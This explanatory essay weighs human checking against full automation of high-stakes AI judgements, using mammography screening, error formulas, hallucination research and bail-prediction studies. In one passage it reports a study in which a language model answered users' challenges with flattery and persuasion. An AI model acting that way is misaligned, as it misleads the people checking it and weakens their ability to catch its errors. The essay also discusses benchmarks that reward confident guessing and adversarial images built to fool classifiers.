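# Do AI Pattern-Matchers Need Human Checking? The Case For and Against Fully Automating High-Stakes Judgement

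## What it means for a person to check an AI decision

Human checking of AI means that a person reviews a machine's output before it takes effect. It matters most for high-stakes judgements, which are decisions about a particular case where a mistake can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood, or cause a large, irreversible loss. Many such judgements now involve software, and people disagree about whether a person should still review them.

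In 2021, Linköping University Hospital in Sweden adopted a program called Transpara to analyse mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in breast cancer screening. The program marks suspicious spots on the image and produces a raw score from 0 to 98 and an overall score from 1 to 10 for the examination, according to Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), who modelled the costs and health gains of screening with it in Sweden. One radiologist reads the images of women whose overall score is 7 or lower, and two read the rest. The program's score therefore determines how many radiologists check the images, but the radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

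### How the software arrives at an answer

Transpara's developers trained a neural network on past mammograms instead of writing out rules for what a tumour looks like. A neural network is made of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting those strengths when it makes mistakes. After enough rounds, the early layers of an image network respond to edges and basic shapes, and the deeper layers to combinations of them. The trained network then passes a new image through the same connections and outputs a number.

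Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way from text, and they produce text that is likely to come next given the patterns in their training. Both are pattern-matching systems because their outputs come from statistical regularities in data. Such a system can be wrong even when it works exactly as its makers built it. For example, a high score means that a mammogram resembles earlier images of cancer, but a mammogram of a healthy breast can resemble them too.

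A score becomes a decision only when someone picks a cut-off. In cancer screening, a false positive is a healthy woman who scores above the cut-off and returns for tests she did not need, and a false negative is a woman with cancer who scores below it and goes home undiagnosed. Lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives but adds false positives. The ratio of false positives to false negatives depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of people screened who have the disease.

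The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sent each examination to one or two readers according to its risk score and also gave the radiologists decision support. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group. Sensitivity, the share of existing cancers that screening found, was 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5%.

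For 10,000 women, those figures imply about 80 cancers, of which screening finds 64 and misses 16, and about 149 false alarms among the 9,920 women without cancer. So roughly seven in ten of the women recalled are healthy, even though the process correctly clears about 98.5% of healthy women. Most recalls were also false alarms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, where two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. Of the 99,013 women screened, only 19.8% of those recalled had cancer.

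Accuracy is also a poor measure when the condition is rare. A rule that declared every woman healthy would miss every tumour but still be right about 99.2% of the time, compared with the roughly 98.4% implied by the MASAI figures.

### Before, during and after the decision

The usual name for a person's role in an AI decision is "human in the loop", a phrase that covers several different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation the human prevented harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplied labels and feedback for training. These roles now merge in AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and stop to ask the user's permission along the way.

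Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process stops without them, and a switch if it continues and they can only redirect it. On their account, "the computer acts if the human approves" differs in kind from "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", although an older scale of automation levels put the two next to each other, as though they differed only in degree.

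| Form of involvement | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | Before each output takes effect | The process stops | A radiologist signs off every mammogram |
| Live monitoring | While the system runs | The system carries on | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots |
| Review afterwards | Once decisions have taken effect | The decisions stand | A manager reads the day's log and adjusts the settings |
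| Sample audit | Afterwards, on a fraction of cases | Errors in the sample stay hidden | A second radiologist rereads one in a hundred "clear" results |
| Appeal | After the affected person objects | The decision stands | A refused borrower asks for a fresh look |

In the strict sense, a human check means that a person reviews each decision before it takes effect. Full automation means no person sees the decision before then, though people may still write the rules, audit samples and hear appeals.

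Live monitoring is a human check if the operator sees each case in time to stop it, but if the operator sees only totals on a dashboard, the individual decisions are fully automated. The check does not have to be immediate, so holding a batch of decisions overnight for someone to read also counts. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The car's braking is fully automated but its lane changes are not, so it makes more sense to ask whether a decision is fully automated than whether a machine is.

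Assigning a person to review an AI decision does not guarantee that anyone examines the case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening, and a reviewer can fail at any of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". A plainer term is nominal review, meaning a formal check in which nobody really examines the case.

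Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux point out that having a person click "approve" on everything could be enough to take a decision outside that wording. The AI Act requires more. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In its *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, even if a person signs off later.

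### The arithmetic of checking

If a person really checks the AI's outputs, counting the outcomes shows whether the check reduces mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's job as a detection problem, in which the person has to pick out the wrong outputs from the right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) lists four possible outcomes: the person accepts a right output, accepts a wrong one, overrides a wrong one, or overrides a right one.

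Three numbers are enough to work out the result. Let *e* be the machine's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker corrects, and *f* the false override rate, the share of right outputs that the checker changes to wrong ones. Then:

**error after checking = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f**

The first term counts the machine's errors that slip past the checker, and the second counts the errors that the checker adds. Take a checker who corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils 2% of the right ones. These values are for illustration only. Over 10,000 decisions:

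| | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the machine | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs the checker lets through | 500 | 50 |
| Right outputs the checker spoils | 180 | 198 |
| Errors after checking | 680 (6.8%) | 248 (2.48%) |

Checking cuts the weaker machine's error rate from 10% to 6.8% but raises the stronger machine's from 1% to 2.48%. The checker is equally skilled in both cases, but the stronger machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. Checking reduces errors only when the machine's own error rate, *e*, is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 3.8% for this checker. Extra vigilance alone would not make checking the stronger machine worthwhile, because a checker who caught every error but still spoiled 2% of right answers would leave an error rate of 1.98%. To improve on the stronger machine at a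 catch rate of 50%, the checker would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200.

The false override rate is easy to overlook. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which works out which cases to send to people, assumes the reviewer is always right. In the formula, that means *c* = 100% and *f* = 0, so checking can never make decisions worse. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much this assumption matters. If a machine is right two-thirds of the time, people who override a third of its recommendations can end up with accuracy as high as 100% or as low as 33.3%, depending on which recommendations they override.

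*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that used language models as reviewers. The reviewer that detected the most errors did not significantly improve accuracy, partly because it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. The damage would have been worse if the model under review had not ignored most of those false rejections. The experiment can't be used to estimate how people behave, but it shows why a high catch rate is not enough to judge a reviewer by.

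### What the formula leaves out

The formula weights all errors equally, but in screening some errors do more harm than others. In the right-hand column above, the checker fixes 50 errors and creates 198. If the 50 were missed tumours and the 198 were needless recalls, many people would accept the extra recalls. Checking reduces total harm whenever each error the checker fixes does at least four times as much harm as each error the checker adds.

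Review also costs money. Lyth and colleagues put the cost of a radiologist's reading at €2.70 per woman, at 29 women an hour, and the cost of a recall at €370.80. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the rule that review pays when it lowers the probability of error by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. The checker above lowers that probability by 3.2 percentage points when reviewing the machine that errs 10% of the time, so review pays if it costs less than 3.2% of the loss from an error. The checker does not lower the probability of error for the machine that errs 1% of the time, so by this rule review would not pay there even if it were free.

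The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how much time a missed error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested software that checked figures from company accounts, counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Under those assumptions, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. Removing reviewers may not save money either. In the Swedish cost model, the AI-supported programme needed 11,810 fewer human readings per 1,000 women over their screening years, which saved €20,703, but the software licence cost €20,840.

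Human checking also delays decisions, and the harm from delay varies enormously. A mammogram can wait a day to be read, but a car about to hit a pedestrian must respond immediately, and a check that comes too late has a catch rate of zero.

The most awkward omission is that *c* and *f* may change when *e* does. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a person checking a more accurate machine may well catch a smaller share of its errors. It also warns against watching rates alone. If AI tools triple the number of applications reaching an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

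### Four positions

Defenders of checking hold that a person must review every high-stakes output, because pattern-matching systems make errors that look right and cannot be relied on to flag them. Advocates of full automation hold that review should end wherever the machine does better alone than with a checker. Others would let the machine decide the cases it handles reliably and pass the rest to people. Some hold that a person should make certain decisions however accurate the machine becomes, because the people affected are owed a human judgement.

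Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how many errors checkers catch and whether they keep catching them once errors are rare. The MASAI trial, though large, cannot settle this, because it compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. People also disagree about whether a machine's error rate in testing holds up in use, where the cases may be different. Dividing the work between people and machines depends on whether the machine's confidence is a good guide to which of its answers are wrong. Accuracy figures will not resolve the claim that some decisions belong to people, but that claim depends partly on whether the official who signs has considered the case or only approved what the software proposed.

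## The case for checking: wrong answers that look right

People who want every high-stakes output checked point out that pattern-matching systems often give no outward sign of being wrong. A language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, and an image classifier scores any image, even one unlike anything in its training data. A junior doctor facing a case beyond their ability may hesitate or ask a colleague, but software may not, so someone else has to look at the case.

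The best-known version of this argument comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, based on how likely those forms are to occur together and without any reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues thought most of the danger came from how people read the output. People make sense of language by assuming that somebody meant something by it, even when nobody did, which makes automation bias more likely. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. They also objected that nobody is accountable for the truth of generated text, a problem that a named checker would at least address.

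Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, gave a different reason for similar distrust. He argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, works well on most of a given domain but fails unpredictably on the rest. He cited a comparison with aircraft engines, which engineers build from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee, whereas machine learning offers no comparable guarantee. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still object that because a network computes probabilities over possible outcomes, it can predict one that violates a rule that should always hold.

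In the older papers, Bender and colleagues wanted more planning and documentation before anyone built such systems, and Marcus wanted to combine networks with other techniques. They did not ask for a person to review each output. The demand for review comes more from people who use the systems. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses language models heavily in research, writes that they still need considerable supervision. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find the flaw, and then also reads the argument critically.

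### Why language models invent answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with an easier task than writing. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random, and the player has to say which are which. A language model can take this quiz because it assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Let *E* be the number of plausible false statements and *V* the number of valid ones. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

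**share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × (share of quiz answers wrong) − V/E − δ**

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often real text clears the 1/*E* cut-off and how often the model's own text does.

The proof handles the two possible mistakes on the quiz separately. The first is to classify a false statement as valid. This happens only when the model has more than a 1/*E* chance of writing that statement, so a model that misclassifies many false statements also writes many of them. The second is to classify a valid statement as false. If real text often falls below the 1/*E* cut-off, a calibrated model must put a similar share of its own writing there. Valid statements below the cut-off can make up at most *V*/*E* of the model's writing, so the rest of that share must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the quiz.

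A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. A calibrated model that got 10% of the quiz wrong would give a false answer at least 19.5% of the time.

A birthday also can't be inferred from a pattern. Einstein's appears in the training text many times, but a private person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how much is missing from a model's training text. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. By the same logic, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training, should get at least about 20% of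 birthdays wrong.

The bound applies to calibrated models trained to reproduce the full range of their training text, which makes some errors unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues reject the broader claim that language models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite this work as proof of it. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never invent anything.

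Better models also eliminate some errors. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training data, but a web search might find it.

### How tests reward guessing

Developers train the base model further, partly to reduce these inventions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the inventions survive because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that has no information about someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point by guessing and zero by declining, so always guessing gives it a better score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they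 examined work this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that much of the later training relies on people's ratings of answers and can reward confident wording whether or not the answer is correct.

The proposed remedy is to put the penalty in the question. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9, a mistake costs 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect:

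**p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 points**

Answering at 95% confidence gains half a point on average, at 90% it breaks even, and at 80% it loses a point. Ten answers at 80% confidence would gain eight points from the right ones and lose eighteen from the wrong ones. The same algebra works for any threshold *t*, so answering raises the expected score exactly when the confidence *p* is above *t*.

This would make models decline to answer more often, and a person could then check those cases, provided that the model's confidence is accurate. But a model that followed the rule perfectly could still be wrong on almost one in ten of the answers it gave with just over 90% confidence. The 9-point penalty is also arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in use, but they think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem and on who is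 asking. Giving a model access to search does not solve the incentive problem either, because guessing still scores better than declining whenever the search finds nothing.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar cases

Image classifiers can be right for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, a system relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a small mark on each image. A network that learns to look for the mark will score well on that hospital's images. It will be much less accurate at a clinic where every patient walks to a fixed machine, because those images don't have the mark.

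Marcus describes an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang that exposed such shortcuts in sixteen systems for answering questions about a text. In one case, the text said John Elway had led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII, and a system correctly named him as the quarterback. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a made-up "Champ Bowl". With distractors like this one, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. The systems had apparently learned to find a phrase that looked like an answer near words that looked like the question. The original test could not reveal this shortcut because the shortcut worked on it, and the same can happen with current systems, even though they read far better than those from 2017.

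Distribution shift is a related problem, in which the cases a system handles in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from web searches. According to Marcus, it did very well at first and then completely missed the peak of the 2013 season. It relied on a link between illness and searching in past data, and such a link can change without any change to the software.

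A system can become less useful when the population changes, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the MASAI trial's AI-supported group, roughly 30% of the women recalled had cancer. If a clinic used the same process on a population with half as many cancers, it would find about 32 cancers per 10,000 women and still recall about 149 healthy women, so only 18% of those recalled would have cancer. A new scanner could cause a bigger problem because it changes the images. If specificity fell from 98.5% to 95%, the original population would have about 496 false alarms per 10,000 women instead of 149.

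An experiment Marcus ran in 1997 shows why a network may give no warning when it is wrong. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They could then copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, copying 15 as 14, for example. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. They copied the other digits correctly, so the answer was off by only one and looked reasonable. Today's models can copy odd numbers, but Belle and Marcus maintain that networks still have no built-in way to deal with a world unlike their training data, and that the usual fix, continual retraining, is often expensive and is not a general solution.

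Distribution shift is a good reason to involve people, since a radiographer knows that the hospital bought a new scanner last week. It is a weaker reason to have a person review every image, because someone who audits a sample each week might notice a rise in false alarms sooner than a radiologist who sees one case at a time.

### How often current models are confidently wrong

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures confident error with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from fields that include health and law. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer carries no penalty. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, giving almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The top score was 33 in a 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*,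 and is 54 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. The real improvement is therefore probably larger than the rise in scores.

The published figures let us calculate how often some models were wrong. The last column is calculated per 100 questions, using the 9-point penalty from Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

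| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score with 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, earlier version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −276 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.8% | 54 | +17 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the new version. Yet about a quarter of its plainly right or plainly wrong answers were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The 9-point penalty puts Claude well below a model that declined every question and scored 0. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody told either model about the penalty and Claude might have declined more often if told.

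Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its absence from the top three net scores implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. It gives few wrong answers largely because it often declines to answer.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that three leading models from late 2025 answered 31% to 76% of questions correctly from memory and 73% to 84% with web search. None of these percentages is an error rate for a clinic or a court, because the questions are deliberately hard, and the memory scores exclude the lookups that many systems in use can do. The higher scores with web search also support the case against checking, since checking helps less when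 a machine makes fewer mistakes.

Defenders of checking reply that the remaining errors are harder to notice. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quotes Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who calls language models "plausibility engines" because their makers optimise them for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth. A mostly correct summary with one false sentence is more dangerous than an obviously absurd answer, which most people will catch. People who have read fifty correct summaries may no longer be looking for errors.

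### The dispute over the label

Matching patterns may not be understanding, but it doesn't follow that a person must check the result. Much of the public argument for checking draws that conclusion from the claim that AI only matches patterns, and leaves out the details above.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is perhaps the most famous in mathematics. He produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under a mocking headline, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), and soon had to add a note for readers who had missed the joke. The parrot analogy has become contested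 enough that two of the four people who wrote the parrots paper published updates on it in 2026, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *🎯🦜*.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. That is a fair point about credit, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Not every recent result needed that much guidance, either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt.

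Belle and Marcus have a better reply. They count a language model that works with a proof checker as a neuro-symbolic system, one that joins a network to software that follows explicit rules. The proof is then evidence for the combination, and little evidence for pattern-matching by itself. This is reasonable, but it means they can no longer infer that an output is untrustworthy just because a pattern-matcher produced it. If adding a proof checker can make that output trustworthy, its reliability depends on the whole system and the tests the output has to pass.

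Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is almost unreadable and would run to 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. People still had to confirm that the formal statement in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, but the decisive test did not require anyone to follow the argument.

The label "pattern-matcher" is also a poor guide because it describes how a system works, not how often it fails. Radiologists learn from past images too. Kalai and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint that language models are merely autocomplete. They write that, from a statistical point of view, producing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker.

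But these proofs do not show that software can read mammograms unchecked. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most high-stakes judgements cannot be tested that way when they are made. A cancer that screening missed may go unnoticed for a year or more. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Marcus still holds that language models are unreliable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he cites disappointing returns for the businesses that use them, although he grants that there is an argument that things are improving.

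### Hidden, shared and unexpected errors

The remaining argument is that some of these systems' errors are hard to see, even for a careful reader. Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of the students' notes generally held up, but the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A reader can question a false statement on the page, but only someone who spoke to the patient or has the recording can tell that a detail is missing.

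Questioning the model may not help much either. In a Harvard study that Axios also reports, consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they believed were wrong. The model often responded with flattery and other forms of persuasion, and used more of them the harder the consultants pushed.

A model can also repeat the same error across many cases. If a thousand doctors each misjudge 1% of their patients, they will mostly misjudge different kinds of patient, and a colleague may well correct the mistake. A single model used by all thousand doctors could have the same 1% error rate but misjudge every patient with a particular implant, and those patients would get the wrong answer whichever doctor they saw.

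Shared errors make it harder to check one model with another. Idrissi warns that different models' errors are not independent and that their agreement does not settle a question. Suppose a model misses 10% of tumours. A second model misses only 5%, but the first model missed all of those too, so together they still miss 5%. A human reader who misses 20% is much less accurate alone, but if those misses were independent of the first model's, the human and that model together would miss only 2%. This example uses invented numbers and ignores false alarms, but it shows how a less accurate person can be the more useful checker. Only experiments can settle whether people's errors are that independent of a model's.

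Finally, these systems can fail where people would not expect it. Marcus lists image classifiers that mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle, yellow and black stripes for a school bus, and a parking sign covered in stickers for a well-stocked refrigerator. Researchers built several of these examples to deceive the software, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, but they show that machines may struggle with tasks people find easy. A checker who has watched the software get a hundred difficult scans right will naturally relax over a simple one, which may be a mistake.

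The case for checking is weaker for hidden errors than for strange ones. Anyone who looks at the turtle will see that it is not a rifle, so a brief human check would catch that error nearly every time. But the more an error looks like a right answer, the less likely a checker is to catch it, and defenders of checking worry most about those errors. Their argument gives good reason to think that a machine's true error rate may be higher than its test results suggest, but it doesn't show that a person would find the extra errors.

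A check is most likely to work when the checker can consult something beyond the output, such as the patient, an earlier scan or the original document. An Arabic speaker who saw the original Facebook post would have caught the mistranslation, but a reviewer who had only the Hebrew could not have learned from it that the man had written "good morning".

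## The case for full automation: people err more than the machine

Advocates of full automation accept that machines make errors that are hard to spot, but point out that human checkers make errors too. People judge the same case differently from one day to the next, they get tired, and there are too few of them. If a checker is less accurate than the machine and overrules it whenever they disagree, the final decisions are only as accurate as the checker would have been alone, and they take longer.

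A checker who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its results by choosing well when to overrule it. For yes-or-no decisions, the checker must be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the machine. The case for full automation rests largely on evidence that experts rarely meet that standard.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula, usually based on past outcomes, combines them. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

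Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, which advocates of automation also count as wins because formulas cost almost nothing to run.

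Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes the same argument about judges, who may need to depart from an algorithm when its data contain a mistake or omit something important.

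Experts see exceptions to a formula too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that when experts are free to depart from a formula, they spoil more correct predictions than they fix wrong ones. This is the same false override problem, observed decades before checking neural networks became a concern.

In most of these studies, the formula and the expert received the same recorded facts, which a person often had to gather first. The studies are good evidence for automating the weighing of facts, but weaker evidence for automating a whole consultation.

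### Noise

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) attribute much of the human disadvantage to unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree. They distinguish this noise from bias, which is error that leans in one direction. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

A standard formula separates the two kinds of error:

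**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Suppose the right premium for a group of similar customers is $1,000. The underwriters are right on average, but their quotes have a standard deviation of $200, so their mean squared error is 200², or 40,000. A program that always quotes $1,100 is biased by $100 but has no noise, so its mean squared error is lower, at 100², or 10,000. The underwriters' errors do not cancel out, because overcharging one customer does not correct the quote for another whom they undercharged.

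But the program repeats its error for every similar customer, just as a shared medical model would for every similar patient. Supporters of automation usually reply that a company can correct a program once for every future customer, whereas it would have to retrain underwriters one at a time, but the company can make that correction only if somebody finds the error.

Blackstone (2026), a surgeon who argues in *AI Reads First* for letting software read scans, writes that radiologists miss a finding that matters in 3% to 4% of imaging studies, a rate that has barely changed since 1949. Tiredness and haste add to human error. Blackstone describes an experiment in which five experienced radiologists missed a major finding in 6 of 60 abdominal scans at their normal pace and in 16 of 60 at twice that pace. Five of the misses at the faster pace were in the simplest cases. The experiment was small,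 but few people would expect rushed readers to do better.

### Judges and bail

Bail decisions are a good test because they depend heavily on a prediction. Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases to predict whether a released defendant would fail to appear in court.

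Comparing the model with judges is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which a human decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign bail cases largely by who is on duty. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so the researchers know how they behaved and don't have to guess about people in jail.

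The model was better than judges at choosing which defendants to jail. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities.

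Those headline figures are less secure than the comparison between strict and lenient judges, because the simulated policy releases some people whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. The estimate is too optimistic if judges jailed people for good reasons that are missing from the data, such as a threat made in court. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in such outcomes relies on unverifiable assumptions.

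The clearest evidence of noise comes from a second model, which Kleinberg and colleagues trained to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. The model reproduced how judges usually weighed a case and left out whatever varied from one hearing to the next, such as the judge's mood. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that judges lose more through inconsistency than they gain from private information.

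A model can also outperform a judge because it is built for a narrower goal. "Crime" in these figures mainly means failing to appear in court. A judge may accept a higher risk of a missed hearing so that a parent can stay with their children, or may worry more about violence. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their policy would also reduce violent crime, which answers part of the objection but leaves open how much a missed hearing should count against a month in jail.

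Not every algorithm beats judges, either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial that gave judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score US courts already use. When the PSA's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation tended to be harsher. *Man and machine* reports that PSA recommendations had higher misclassification and false positive rates than judges deciding alone. A court that automated bail with the PSA could therefore have jailed more people and made more mistakes.

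In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's bail recommendations and could override them. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, using the near-random assignment of cases to account for outcomes they couldn't observe. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm and seemed to make better use of information it lacked.

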